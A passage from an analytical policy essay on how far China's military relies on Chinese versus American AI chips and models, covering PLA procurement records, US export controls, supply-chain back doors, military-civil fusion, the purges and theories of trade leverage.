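Missiles, radars and satellites can mostly use older chips. Their parts must withstand heat, vibration or radiation, and a weapon may stay in service for decades. *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls*, a chapter by the congressional commission USCC, describes China as already a world leader in missile and space technology, though it also lists space as a long-standing American advantage. It expresses doubt that tighter American controls would affect Chinese innovation in those fields. When Washington restricted AI chips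 in October 2022, analysts quoted in Liu's *US ban on chip exports to have little effect on Chinese military* said the banned chips were too advanced for the ban to hurt the PLA yet, but they thought China would need its own chips later.

Recognising a target from a drone takes more computing power, but not the most advanced chips. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, carried Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots. Samsung makes the Orin's processor on an 8-nanometre process. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones by 2023, so Chinese factories could make a comparable part.

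Running a language model at a headquarters requires bigger processors, but not many of them. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so two can load the model, and a few more can serve the headquarters staff. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that one PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s in 2025 for research with a DeepSeek model of that size and a smaller Alibaba model. Slower Chinese chips could do the same job if the laboratory had more of them and more electricity.

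Allen points out that AI chips are also suited to simulating hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons in detail, and better chips produce more detailed results faster. But China topped the world supercomputer rankings in 2016 with processors it had designed itself, so it can do at least some of this work without American chips.

Training the most capable general models is the task that clearly requires very large numbers of the best chips. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial laboratories rather than the government develop China's strongest models. Developers trained many of those models, including DeepSeek's, on American-designed chips before the PLA took an interest in them. A shortage of the best chips would therefore affect the PLA indirectly, by weakening civilian models. For now, foreign hardware probably gives the PLA better AI than a purely Chinese supply chain could. This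 is evidence that AI is valuable to the PLA, but it counts against the claim that domestic AI already serves it better.

### Back doors and remote shut-off

Some imported technology might be dangerous even if foreign suppliers never cut it off. Software in an air-defence headquarters, for example, combines radar tracks and assigns missiles to approaching aircraft. A foreign supplier, or an intelligence service working through one, could hide a back door in the software or the chips that run it. This secret means of access could be used to leak the tracks or shut the system down during an attack. Tests may miss it, because a modern chip contains billions of transistors and a hidden function can lie dormant until it receives a particular signal. If Chinese companies design and make the whole system, foreigners have fewer chances to interfere.

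A supplier that runs a service can cut it off without a back door. On 1 February 2026 Russian forces lost access to Starlink, the satellite internet network of the American company SpaceX, and then struggled to fly drones at long range. A *PLA Daily* article the next month warned against relying too heavily on satellite links to pilot drones, and ISW thinks it may have been written with this case in mind. The article expressed hope that better AI would let drones fly without the link. The case shows the danger of depending on someone else's network, but it is less relevant to chips, because a processor on a sealed military network has no connection through which its maker could switch it off.

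Chinese officials also worry about chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and the company denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, but some PLA units have asked for them. Huang also has a commercial interest in making sales to China look harmless.

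Buying Chinese equipment would not keep every intruder out. The *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported in 2014, citing documents leaked by Snowden, that the National Security Agency had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters. Domestic control prevents tampering by a foreign supplier, but not programming errors, stolen passwords or bribed employees, and a new domestic product may have more undiscovered flaws than a foreign one that thousands of specialists have examined. Still, this is the mechanism in which the origin of the technology matters most directly, because a faster imported chip is of little use to a commander who suspects it will fail in combat.

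### How civilian industry serves the PLA

Kania (2017) explains in *Battlefield Singularity* that military-civil fusion includes universities as well as companies. Drone swarms are an example of what Beijing hopes to gain. Consumer sales pay for factories that make motors, cameras and batteries by the million, which lowers the price of each. Engineers at commercial drone companies learn to fly many aircraft together. The PLA can then buy the drones, recruit the engineers or order a military version. Stokes considers Chinese companies' skill with swarms world-class and thinks the military could quickly put it to use.

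Other civilian strengths transfer less well to the military. China has huge collections of facial-recognition data, but Allen said in *China + AI = Military Advantage?* (Schneider and Zhang, 2023) that such data doesn't necessarily help build a missile guidance system. He thought the military benefited more from people, because a successful AI industry leads universities to train many more graduates in methods that the military can also use.

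Much of this happens through ordinary purchases. PLA units publish requests, and companies, universities and resellers offer to fill them. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for DJI drones, for robot dogs from the manufacturer Unitree and for algorithms from iFlytek, a speech-recognition company. If a reseller fills the order, the manufacturer may never deal with the PLA. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek's are even easier to obtain. Anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, so the PLA can use these models without compelling the company to supply them.

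Chinese law also lets the state compel companies to help when buying from them is not enough. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. These provisions might force a cloud company to hand over data, but they concern intelligence and are a poor basis for ordering it to design a weapon. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 is a better basis, because it lets the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities and give companies production tasks during a mobilisation.

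Lawyers disagree about how far Article 7 reaches. In 2018 Huawei sent American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that no Chinese law let the government order a company to plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording mattered little, because Chinese law does not effectively restrain the party and a company could not count on the courts to protect it. Clarke's argument is persuasive for direct orders on matters the leadership cares about, since few executives would refuse them.

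Officials can force a company to hand over a file far more easily than they can make it put its best engineers on an unprofitable military project. The USCC chapter credits military-civil fusion with rapid progress in AI, but it also describes a defence industry still dominated by inefficient state monopolies. Xi called for closer civil-military cooperation in 2018 and again in July 2026, which he would have had less reason to do if the leadership could simply command private innovation.

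This mechanism doesn't depend on full technological autonomy. The PLA benefits from DJI's success even though the company's drones contain American components. The military needs a large civilian industry it can readily draw on, but that industry can use foreign inputs as long as it can still get them.

### Overtaking the United States

"Leapfrog development" means skipping a stage of technology that others went through, as countries with few landlines did when they adopted mobile phones. China's 2017 AI plan called AI a "historic opportunity" for such a leap in national security, as Allen noted in his 2019 report for CNAS. The argument is that the United States has spent heavily on aircraft carriers, stealth aircraft and precision weapons, and that its armed forces and contractors will keep protecting that investment. AI makes possible cheaper weapons that threaten these expensive ones,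 and China will adopt them sooner because it has less to protect. For example, a long-range unmanned submarine could threaten an American carrier group at a small fraction of the cost of building a rival fleet.

This view had some support in 2019. Allen reported that Chinese military spending had tripled between 2007 and 2017, and that officers widely accepted that much of their equipment was obsolete. By 2026 the PLA had its own favoured projects to defend, including the swarms and large drones that ISW describes. Xi's purges have made it riskier for officers to question those projects. The only remaining members of the commission that commands the armed forces are Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a disciplinary official who, according to Lim, has never commanded troops in the field.

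The PLA's inexperience is another problem, as China has not fought a major war since 1979. According to the Indian Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), PLA writings often treat AI as a shortcut around this inexperience. However, a system that learns from exercises will also learn their mistakes. Stokes adds that the PLA could copy or steal foreign designs earlier in its modernisation, whereas intelligentized warfare requires it to invent both the technology and the way to use it. In *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (2024), a study from a Taiwanese defence institute, Chai and Hsieh expect China to remain behind the United States in military AI in the short term, partly because of American controls. They warn that the PLA could still compensate by concentrating on particular kinds of combat or by using existing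 equipment in new ways.

The hope of overtaking the United States only partly supports self-reliance. A military that wants to advance quickly should use the best technology it can get today, including foreign technology. But China can't easily pull ahead of the United States with equipment that Washington chooses to sell it. The American government has let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 but not the B300, which ISW describes as significantly more powerful. If China relied on Nvidia, it would stay behind for as long as Washington wanted. Chinese chips would remove that limit only once they were better than the ones Washington lets Nvidia sell to China.

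### Does it matter who owns the technology?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that over several decades, the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely gains more power than the one with the best inventors or the biggest firms in a new industry. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, improve over time and become useful in almost every industry. They pay off slowly because companies have to reorganise their work and train people to use them. Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) examines three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts, helped by a large supply of practically trained engineers.

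Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the idea to war in *Engines of Power* (2023), using electricity as their main case. They found that electricity affected militaries broadly and slowly, partly by making the civilian economy more productive. Armies gained most when they could draw on a strong electrical industry. Stokes relies on their work when he calls AI a general-purpose technology and expects most of its near-term effects on the PLA to be narrow and gradual.

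If Ding is right, the PLA should care less about who designed its chips and more about how many depots, repair shops and headquarters use AI well. A supply depot that predicts which engines will fail benefits equally from an Nvidia processor and an equally good Huawei one. Making the depot wait for a worse domestic chip would slow adoption, and Ding has argued elsewhere that China is already weaker at spreading technology than at producing it. But *Engines of Power* gives Beijing a reason to want a strong AI industry at home, and a hostile supplier can suddenly cut off adoption that depends on it. Open-weight models make the choice between foreign and domestic chips somewhat easier. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that these models reduce the computing power needed to use AI, so Chinese manufacturers can spread it and gather industrial data with less need for the best chips.

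Ding's theory has limits as a guide to war. His cases unfold over decades, but a war over Taiwan could end before wide adoption made much difference. Some inventions also matter without spreading. The atomic bomb gave its first owner an enormous advantage while only a few thousand people knew how to make one. If a single advanced model could break into an enemy's command network, early access to it might matter more than a well-run supply system. Ding's account is more convincing for maintenance, logistics and routine planning, which take up most of an army's effort. In these areas, the PLA's shortage of skilled people, which Stokes lists among its main obstacles, could hold it back even if all its chips were Chinese.

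## Does the Chinese military run on Chinese technology?

The PLA runs on a mixture of Chinese and foreign technology. Its units increasingly ask for language models made in China, and many of their tenders require domestic equipment. Yet units have kept looking for Nvidia's chips for years after Washington restricted them. Most of the public evidence comes from purchasing notices, which the PLA posts online so that companies can bid. The notices are good evidence of what Chinese officers want, weaker evidence of what the PLA owns, and very little evidence of how well any of it works.

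### What PLA units ask for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a CSET study, examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to select these requests from a larger collection. The model also translated them, and the researchers then read a large subset themselves.

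The total of 9,000 is a generous count. CSET included AI software, hardware that might carry AI, and projects that only gathered data. It also counted both early notices of plans to buy and formal tenders, so a single project could appear more than once. CSET found no requests for major weapons systems, but it had no access to classified purchases.

The requests are often specific. One unit wanted software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted algorithms to pick out objects in sonar recordings, or tools to forecast unrest from news reports and social media. Many requests concerned ways to find American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA is running many cheap experiments and expects some to fail. Other researchers will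 struggle to check these examples, because the notices are no longer online and CSET withheld references to individual documents as too sensitive.

In their April 2026 follow-up, McFaul and Bresnick describe requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025, for example, a PLA unit asked for a system that used a DeepSeek model to translate documents, extract key information and analyse flight paths. Another unit wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. DeepSeek seems to be the favourite. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025).

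Many of the documents also require domestic technology, and some suppliers can provide it. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, describes 100 Trust, a private company that won one of the PLA's biggest contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. Its computing equipment relies mainly on Huawei's processors and AI chips. PLA researchers say DeepSeek's models need less computing power and so can do useful work on Huawei chips that are slower than the best foreign ones. Because the model, chips and supplier are all Chinese, this arrangement is close to what Beijing means by self-reliance.

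It is less clear how common such systems are. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of procurement notices over six months that called for DeepSeek. The platform carrying them posts about 25,000 notices a day for goods of every kind. According to BusinessWorld, Reuters confirmed that PLA-affiliated organisations wanted and used Huawei chips, but could not verify all the tenders the foundation had seen.

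### The demand for American chips

*PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, summarises a study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 records named a specific AI chip. Nvidia's A100 appeared in 177 of them, more than any other model, and its faster successor, the H100, appeared in 58. Nvidia also made slower versions of both chips for China to comply with American rules, until Washington restricted those too. The A800, the slower version of the A100, appeared in 70 records, and the H800, the slower version of the H100, appeared in 17.

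Some of the 177 records naming the A100 may date from before October 2022, when Washington banned its sale to China, because Nvidia had launched the chip more than two years earlier. The 58 records naming the H100 are stronger evidence of demand for banned chips, because Washington restricted the H100 before it was widely available. The published counts cover only Nvidia's chips, so they can't be used to calculate what share of the PLA's purchases were Chinese.

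The buyers included the Rocket Force, the Air Force, the Cyberspace Force and military universities. One cyber unit required its servers to run a password-cracking program, which suggests a use beyond academic research. The largest contract in the study, worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million), was for a cluster of 474 servers at the National University of Defense Technology. If each server held eight AI chips, a common arrangement, the cluster would have nearly 3,800. For comparison, DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips.

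Some military buyers wanted Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), which presents the same study, found that such servers frequently disguised American chips. This also affects how to interpret CSET's evidence, because a company that wins a PLA tender requiring domestic equipment may still deliver a Chinese server with an American processor in it.

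The PLA also depends on American chips indirectly, through the Chinese models trained on them. McFaul and Bresnick add that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories reportedly trained their models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. Recorded Future (2025), a cybersecurity company, judged it very likely that the PLA's intelligence tools use models from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones.

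Relying on foreign models carries different risks from relying on foreign chips. Once a PLA unit has downloaded an open-weight model, no foreign government can take it back, although the next version may never be released. A model that runs on an American company's servers is easier to cut off. Chinese models already trained on Nvidia chips will keep working under a chip embargo, but the embargo could hinder the training of their successors and the PLA's ability to replace and expand its own chip supply.

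### From a request to a working system

The PLA laboratory mentioned earlier asked for sixteen H100s in 2025. Its notice shows that it wanted the chips and suggests that it thought a Chinese company could get them. But perhaps nobody bid, or the winning company failed to deliver. Even if the chips arrived, the laboratory might have used them for a short study and then abandoned the idea. *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, The Wire China's article about the WireScreen study, is accordingly more cautious than WireScreen's own headline. The article says that military agencies "attempted to purchase" Nvidia hardware, while WireScreen says they had been acquiring it.

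A contract award notice is better evidence than a request. In an earlier study, CSET found 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 different organisations in 2023 and 2024. That is roughly one award for every three requests in CSET's later study. This ratio is not a success rate, because several requests can concern the same project and the PLA may not publish every award.

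A more recent case comes closer to proving a purchase. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, recorded buying two of Nvidia's H200 chips for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000). Baptista (2026), in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, found the record in a review of 26 procurement and corporate documents. Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before announcing the winner, which makes it more likely that the chips existed. However, the purchase is poor evidence of military use, because it was only two chips, the buyer was the university's management school, and the university has close ties to the PLA but is not part of it.

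The same university also rented computing power. In January 2026 its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each, to adapt and train AI models. In April another of its institutes paid to use at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid simulations. PLA units rent as well, according to WireScreen's study, which includes a 20-million-yuan agreement between the military's logistics force and a commercial computing company. Units that rent never take possession of the chips, so a count of military chip purchases understates the PLA's use of American computing power.

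Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much American-designed AI hardware the PLA uses. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced hardware of this kind between 2023 and 2026, but they say they can't judge the scale of its use from the documents. CSET promised fuller studies of the PLA's requests for language models and computing power, which should make it easier to tell how common such requests are. Even a complete count, however, wouldn't show how many chips the PLA received or what it did with them.

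### Can the PLA do without Nvidia?

As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang told CNN in July 2025 that the PLA could not rely on American chips because the supply could be limited at any time. This argument is very close to Xi's case for self-reliance. Huang added that China had plenty of supercomputers of its own and did not need Nvidia's chips to build up its military.

American critics answer that PLA units are trying to get the chips. In its November 2026 annual report, the USCC concluded that China was seeking to evade export controls to obtain the advanced chips it needs for its plans for intelligentized warfare. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that the commission found Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's, still behind those of the American firms Nvidia and AMD. The Pentagon similarly noted in its December 2025 report on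 the PLA that the Chinese military remained reliant on American AI chips, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that wants tougher policies towards China.

When Reuters asked Nvidia in 2025 about Chinese military research that used its chips, the company replied that small numbers of old, second-hand products did not endanger American security. It also said that restricted chips would be useless for military purposes without its support, software and maintenance. The first point is partly persuasive, since researchers may have bought the chips before the controls began. The second is overstated, because a laboratory can run a simulation on an A100 chip for years without contacting Nvidia, and the company's software is widely available.

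Huang's critics have interests of their own. McFaul and Bresnick argue for tighter controls, and WireScreen's customers include companies that need to know whom they may legally supply. Still, much of the disagreement is about what it means to "rely" on a chip. The uses that CSET and Reuters describe are mostly research, simulation and data analysis. If Nvidia chips became unavailable during a war, this work would slow down, but drones and missiles that used other processors would still fly. So Huang may well be right that the PLA would not build an important weapon around a chip that Washington can withhold, but the records contradict any wider claim that the PLA has no use for Nvidia.

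A larger number of Huawei's slower chips could do some of these jobs, but PLA buyers have kept seeking Nvidia's despite what WireScreen describes as failed tenders, shortages of suppliers and higher costs. This suggests that the Chinese alternatives have drawbacks too. Besides speed, one likely drawback is that engineers have written a huge amount of AI code for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to Huawei's takes work.

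The failed tenders support Beijing's worry about dependence. Even in peacetime, a foreign government made it harder for Chinese military units to get equipment they wanted. Stan (2026), in *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*, reports that the USCC believes export controls are keeping the Chinese military behind. If the USCC is right, the controls are doing to the PLA what Xi warned about in 2018.

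But the records also show that China's autonomy remains incomplete in the area where Xi called it essential. Eight years after his speech, parts of the military and its universities were still trying to buy American processors. The Chinese companies in the *Science and Technology Daily*'s 2018 series made a similar choice, buying foreign components because they doubted the domestic ones. Each unit has a good reason to want the better chip for its own project, but together these choices deprive Chinese chipmakers of military customers who could help them improve.

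Beijing may accept the military's use of foreign technology for now. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, sees Beijing following much the same strategy that Allen described in 2019, using foreign technology while building a domestic replacement. On this view, a PLA laboratory's use of Nvidia chips is consistent with the policy of self-reliance as long as the laboratory could switch to Chinese chips if it had to. The purchasing records can't show whether it could make that switch.

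### Data, testing and trust

Even if Huawei could supply every chip the PLA wanted, the PLA would face several other obstacles to using AI in war, according to Chinese military experts. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) reviewed 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed such obstacles. PLA personnel wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the experts thought that the United States was ahead in military AI. Only a few of the articles stressed the need for Chinese semiconductors, but nearly all the articles appeared before the American chip controls of October 2022.

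The experts worried more about data. Those at a naval academy in Dalian complained that the PLA kept some of its records on paper and seldom digitised them, so other parts of the military couldn't use them to train AI. Others worried that the PLA has no recent war to learn from and must train its AI on exercises, which are smaller and less intense than combat. Even real combat data would be hard to label correctly, because an enemy tries to make one thing look like another.

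The PLA's efforts to track ships illustrate the difficulty. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for systems that learn the normal pattern of sea traffic from the signals most vessels broadcast to avoid collisions. Such a system could notice a ship that suddenly stops broadcasting. But in a war over Taiwan, warships would hide their positions, use decoys and jam sensors, and merchant ships would flee or change course. Years of peacetime signals contain few examples of this behavior. Better chips would ease the shortage of data somewhat by helping the PLA simulate such a battle, but the simulation's accuracy would still depend on its designers' guesses about how the enemy would fight.

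Testing is another weakness. Several experts wrote that the PLA lacked agreed standards for evaluating AI, and that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. A drone has to work both alone and in a swarm, where one failed communications link can affect the rest. Without good tests, officers can't tell which systems to trust. The experts feared that soldiers would ignore advice they couldn't understand, or follow it too readily. Some warned that an unreliable system could fire on friendly troops or cause unwanted escalation.

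These articles have limits as evidence. Their writers may not have known about secret programmes, and censorship may have kept the harshest criticism out of print. Bresnick also treated some recommendations as signs of weakness, reasonably assuming that Chinese authors find it safer to suggest an improvement than to criticise the PLA. Above all, the articles were written too early to cover the language models that PLA units now want.

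More recent writing suggests that some of the doubts remain, and they concern problems that Chinese ownership of a model does not fix. The Jamestown Foundation cites researchers at a PLA artillery and air-defence academy who thought DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small autonomous vehicles. They preferred its V3 model, but reported that it sometimes gave dangerous advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Their preference is odd, because DeepSeek released the main versions of both models at the same size, 671 billion parameters. Other evaluations found unpredictable delays and tests too small to support firm conclusions.

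The American military has many of the same problems, as Bresnick notes, so they may not put the PLA further behind. The clearest exception is the PLA's lack of combat experience. Technological autonomy would help with one of the shortages the experts described, the shortage of sensors. The vice-chairman of a Chinese sensor industry group reported fears that companies would find it "impossible" to get the most advanced technology from abroad.

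### Commanders who distrust their officers

Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is especially interested in AI that supports decision-making because its leaders doubt their officers' judgement. For about a decade, Chinese military newspapers have repeated a slogan, the "five incapables", according to which some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises.

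An AI system could help a weak commander by sorting reports and suggesting plans. But someone still has to recognise bad suggestions, which takes the judgement that the PLA believes many of its officers lack. A commander who has never fought may find it hard to reject a confidently worded recommendation, especially if he expects to be blamed for ignoring it.

The PLA's political structure adds to the problem. Political commissars share authority with commanders, and party committees make important decisions collectively. This arrangement protects the party's control but may be too slow for the rapid decisions that PLA writers expect from AI. Senior leaders could also use AI to watch and direct junior units more closely, which would give junior officers even less practice making their own decisions. Lee's *Overtaking on the Curve* found in 2023 that the PLA was still struggling with the institutional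 reforms it needed to use AI effectively in its current operations.

### The purges

Since 2023 Xi has removed many of the people who would have to carry out such reforms. Officials who buy weapons were among the early targets. In July 2023 the PLA's Equipment Development Department, which oversees major purchases, asked the public for evidence of corruption in procurement going back to October 2017. Li Shangfu had run the department for most of that period. He lost his post as defence minister in October 2023, and the party expelled him for bribery the following June.

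The purges then moved up the chain of command. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general in the PLA, who had once overseen its weapons purchases. These cases help explain why the commission has only one member left besides Xi.

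Defence companies lost their leaders too. In February 2025, the party expelled Tan Ruisong, a former chairman of AVIC, the state company that makes China's fighter jets. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that the arms revenue of China's largest weapons companies fell by 10 percent in 2024, and linked the drop to corruption cases that had delayed or cancelled major contracts.

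The purges' effect on military AI is harder to measure. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to avoid risky projects and to report success whatever the results. Such reporting is particularly harmful for AI, which improves only if its users admit its mistakes. But the purges may also save money by removing officials who took bribes to buy bad equipment, and the new leaders may be more willing to try new technology.

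CSET's evidence suggests that small projects, at least, survived the early stages of the procurement investigation. The PLA issued its 9,000 AI-related requests in 2023 and 2024, while investigators were examining its procurement system. Units can probably order a six-month trial without much attention from their superiors. Equipping the whole force after a successful trial requires a large contract, which senior officers must approve at a time when approving such contracts has ended several careers.

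## How does dependence become foreign pressure, and does autonomy remove it?

Beijing argues that foreign governments can exploit China's need for their technology, and that China can end this danger by making the technology itself. Research on trade and power largely supports the first claim, but the second is weaker. In 2025 the United States backed down on several measures against China, but mainly because China was withholding materials that American factories needed, while China still could not replace the best foreign chips.

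### Trade as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic theory of how trade dependence becomes foreign pressure in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In the 1930s Germany bought so much from its smaller south-eastern neighbours that they could hardly risk quarrelling with it. By 1938 it was buying more than half of Bulgaria's exports.

Hirschman described two ways in which trade makes a state powerful. Through the "supply effect", imports strengthen a country directly, for example by providing oil or metals that it can store for a war. Through the "influence effect", a country gains power over partners that need its trade, because it can threaten to stop trading with them. The threat is stronger when a partner gains more from the trade and when finding a replacement would be longer and more painful. Nvidia chips in a PLA laboratory involve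 both effects, because they make the laboratory more capable and also let Washington threaten to cut off the supply.

The economist Eichengreen recalls that the book "sank like a stone" and that other economists rarely cited it. Governments' recent use of trade to coerce other countries has revived interest in it. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, tested the theory on trade between countries from 2001 to 2021. In their measure, country A has more power over country B when A supplies a larger share of B's imports, and less when B supplies a larger share of A's. Goods that are hard to buy elsewhere count for more. On this measure, Taiwan has considerable power for its size because so many countries need its chips.

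Liu and Yang compared this measure with a database of 19 million diplomatic events, ranging from offers to negotiate to military threats. When the power gap between two countries widened by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, their dealings increased by an average of 38.4 percent the next year. The effect was stronger for complex goods with few substitutes. Because diplomacy can also change trade, the researchers repeated the test using changes in power predicted from older import patterns and each exporter's sales to the rest of the world, and the result held.

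This is good evidence that dependence leads governments to negotiate, but it doesn't show that the dependent side then gives way, because the researchers could not tell what would have happened without the negotiations. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports that they also found China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. The measure covers goods that one country sells directly to another, so it misses much of America's power over China's chip supply, which works through companies in other countries. China could therefore still be vulnerable in the way Beijing describes.

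### Control of the hubs

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state can have power over trade that never crosses its borders. Many global networks run through a few hubs because new users benefit from joining a hub that others already use. Businesses built these hubs to save money, but a government with legal authority over one can use it to coerce others.

Such a government can watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect" after a prison design in which one guard could observe every inmate. It can also shut others out, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Governments have used SWIFT, the Belgium-based service that banks use to send each other payment instructions, in both ways. The United States obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 European sanctions forced the service to disconnect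 Iranian banks.

A hub is of little use to a government that lacks the laws and agencies to control it. Snowden's documents showed that Washington could collect huge amounts of internet data from American companies, but it had no comparable legal means of making those companies cut other countries off. Some markets have no hub at all, such as oil, which Farrell and Newman say has so many sellers that no single point controls the trade.

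The hubs of chip manufacturing are the handful of companies that make the most advanced machines and design software. A modern factory needs products from most of them. In 2019, before the United States made its fullest use of these hubs, Farrell and Newman expected countries that feared being cut off from such networks to isolate themselves from them, reshape them, or use the networks' effects against more powerful opponents. Isolation leads towards technological autonomy, and using the networks' effects against opponents is counter-leverage.

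### How American rules reach foreign factories

When the United States added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, the restrictions at first covered only American products and foreign products with enough American content. A chip made in Taiwan might contain almost nothing American, so TSMC could still sell it to Huawei.

Washington closed most of the gap with the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) extended the rule to Huawei in May 2020, and broadened it that August. The current version, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explains it, asks how a factory made a product and who will receive it. In the case of a Taiwanese chip, it works like this:

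1. An American company uses listed American technology to develop a machine that etches silicon, and sells it to a factory in Taiwan.
2. The machine is a major part of the factory's production line, so the chips count as products of American technology even though they contain no American parts.
3. The factory knows that a particular batch is going to Huawei, which carries a special mark on the Entity List.
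4. The factory therefore needs an American licence to sell a Taiwanese chip to a Chinese customer.

TSMC has a strong reason to obey the rule, because if it doesn't, it could lose the American machines, spare parts and software it needs to serve all its other customers. Washington's leverage over Huawei therefore depends on its leverage over TSMC.

The United States later applied the same idea more widely. In December 2024 it created two more foreign direct product rules and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. This Affiliates Rule made it harder for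 a listed company to buy through a subsidiary, but it suddenly restricted many companies that Washington had never named.

These rules make autonomy harder to achieve. A chip that a Chinese factory makes on American machines can still fall under American law, and Washington can block supplies of more machines or parts. In *China's Move to Greater Self Reliance* (2021), Segal describes one early attempt to escape this problem. The chip manufacturer SMIC planned a trial production line without American equipment, but it would make chips at 40 nanometres, a process many years behind the leading factories.

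American control is also limited because Washington needs companies and governments in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to cooperate. Farrell and Newman thought the most likely way for the United States to lose its power over global networks was for allies to decide that it was abusing that power and build alternatives.

### What autonomy and counter-leverage change

An invented example helps distinguish the two defences. Suppose country B supplies chips to country A and then stops. A has enough chips in stock for three months but needs twelve months to find substitutes, so it goes without chips for nine months and loses 10 a month, or 90 in total. Over those nine months, B loses 4 a month in sales, or 36 in total.

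A could prepare by becoming autonomous enough to find substitutes in only six months. Alternatively, it could remain dependent but withhold something worth 8 a month to B for as long as the shortage lasts. B would then lose 12 a month, or 108 over nine months.

| A's preparation | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 36 |
| Finds substitutes in six months | 30 | 12 |
| Stays dependent but withholds something B needs | 90 | 108 |
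| Does both | 30 | 36 |

Autonomy reduces A's loss by two-thirds, but A still loses two and a half times as much as B. Counter-leverage does not reduce A's loss, but it makes the cut-off hurt B more than A.

In bargaining, autonomy changes which demands A should accept, while counter-leverage changes whether B should carry out its threat. A does better to give in whenever it would lose less from the concession than from the cut-off. Without preparation, A should accept any demand that means a loss of up to 90, but with autonomy that limit falls to 30. B gains from cutting off an unprepared A if the prize is worth more than 36. If A can hit back, the prize must be worth more than 108.

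Counter-leverage is therefore useful mainly as a deterrent. If B cuts off the chips anyway, because it is angry or has misjudged A, a dependent A suffers the full 90. Autonomy would protect A even in that case.

In a real dispute, A would lose income from the goods it withheld, and B would have stocks and substitutes. B might also never win back a customer that had learned to do without its goods, so its losses could continue long after A's had ended. A government's willingness to endure losses matters as much as their size. An American president who faces car workers and an election may find a loss of 30 harder to bear than China's leaders find a loss of 90.

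### Xi's two instructions

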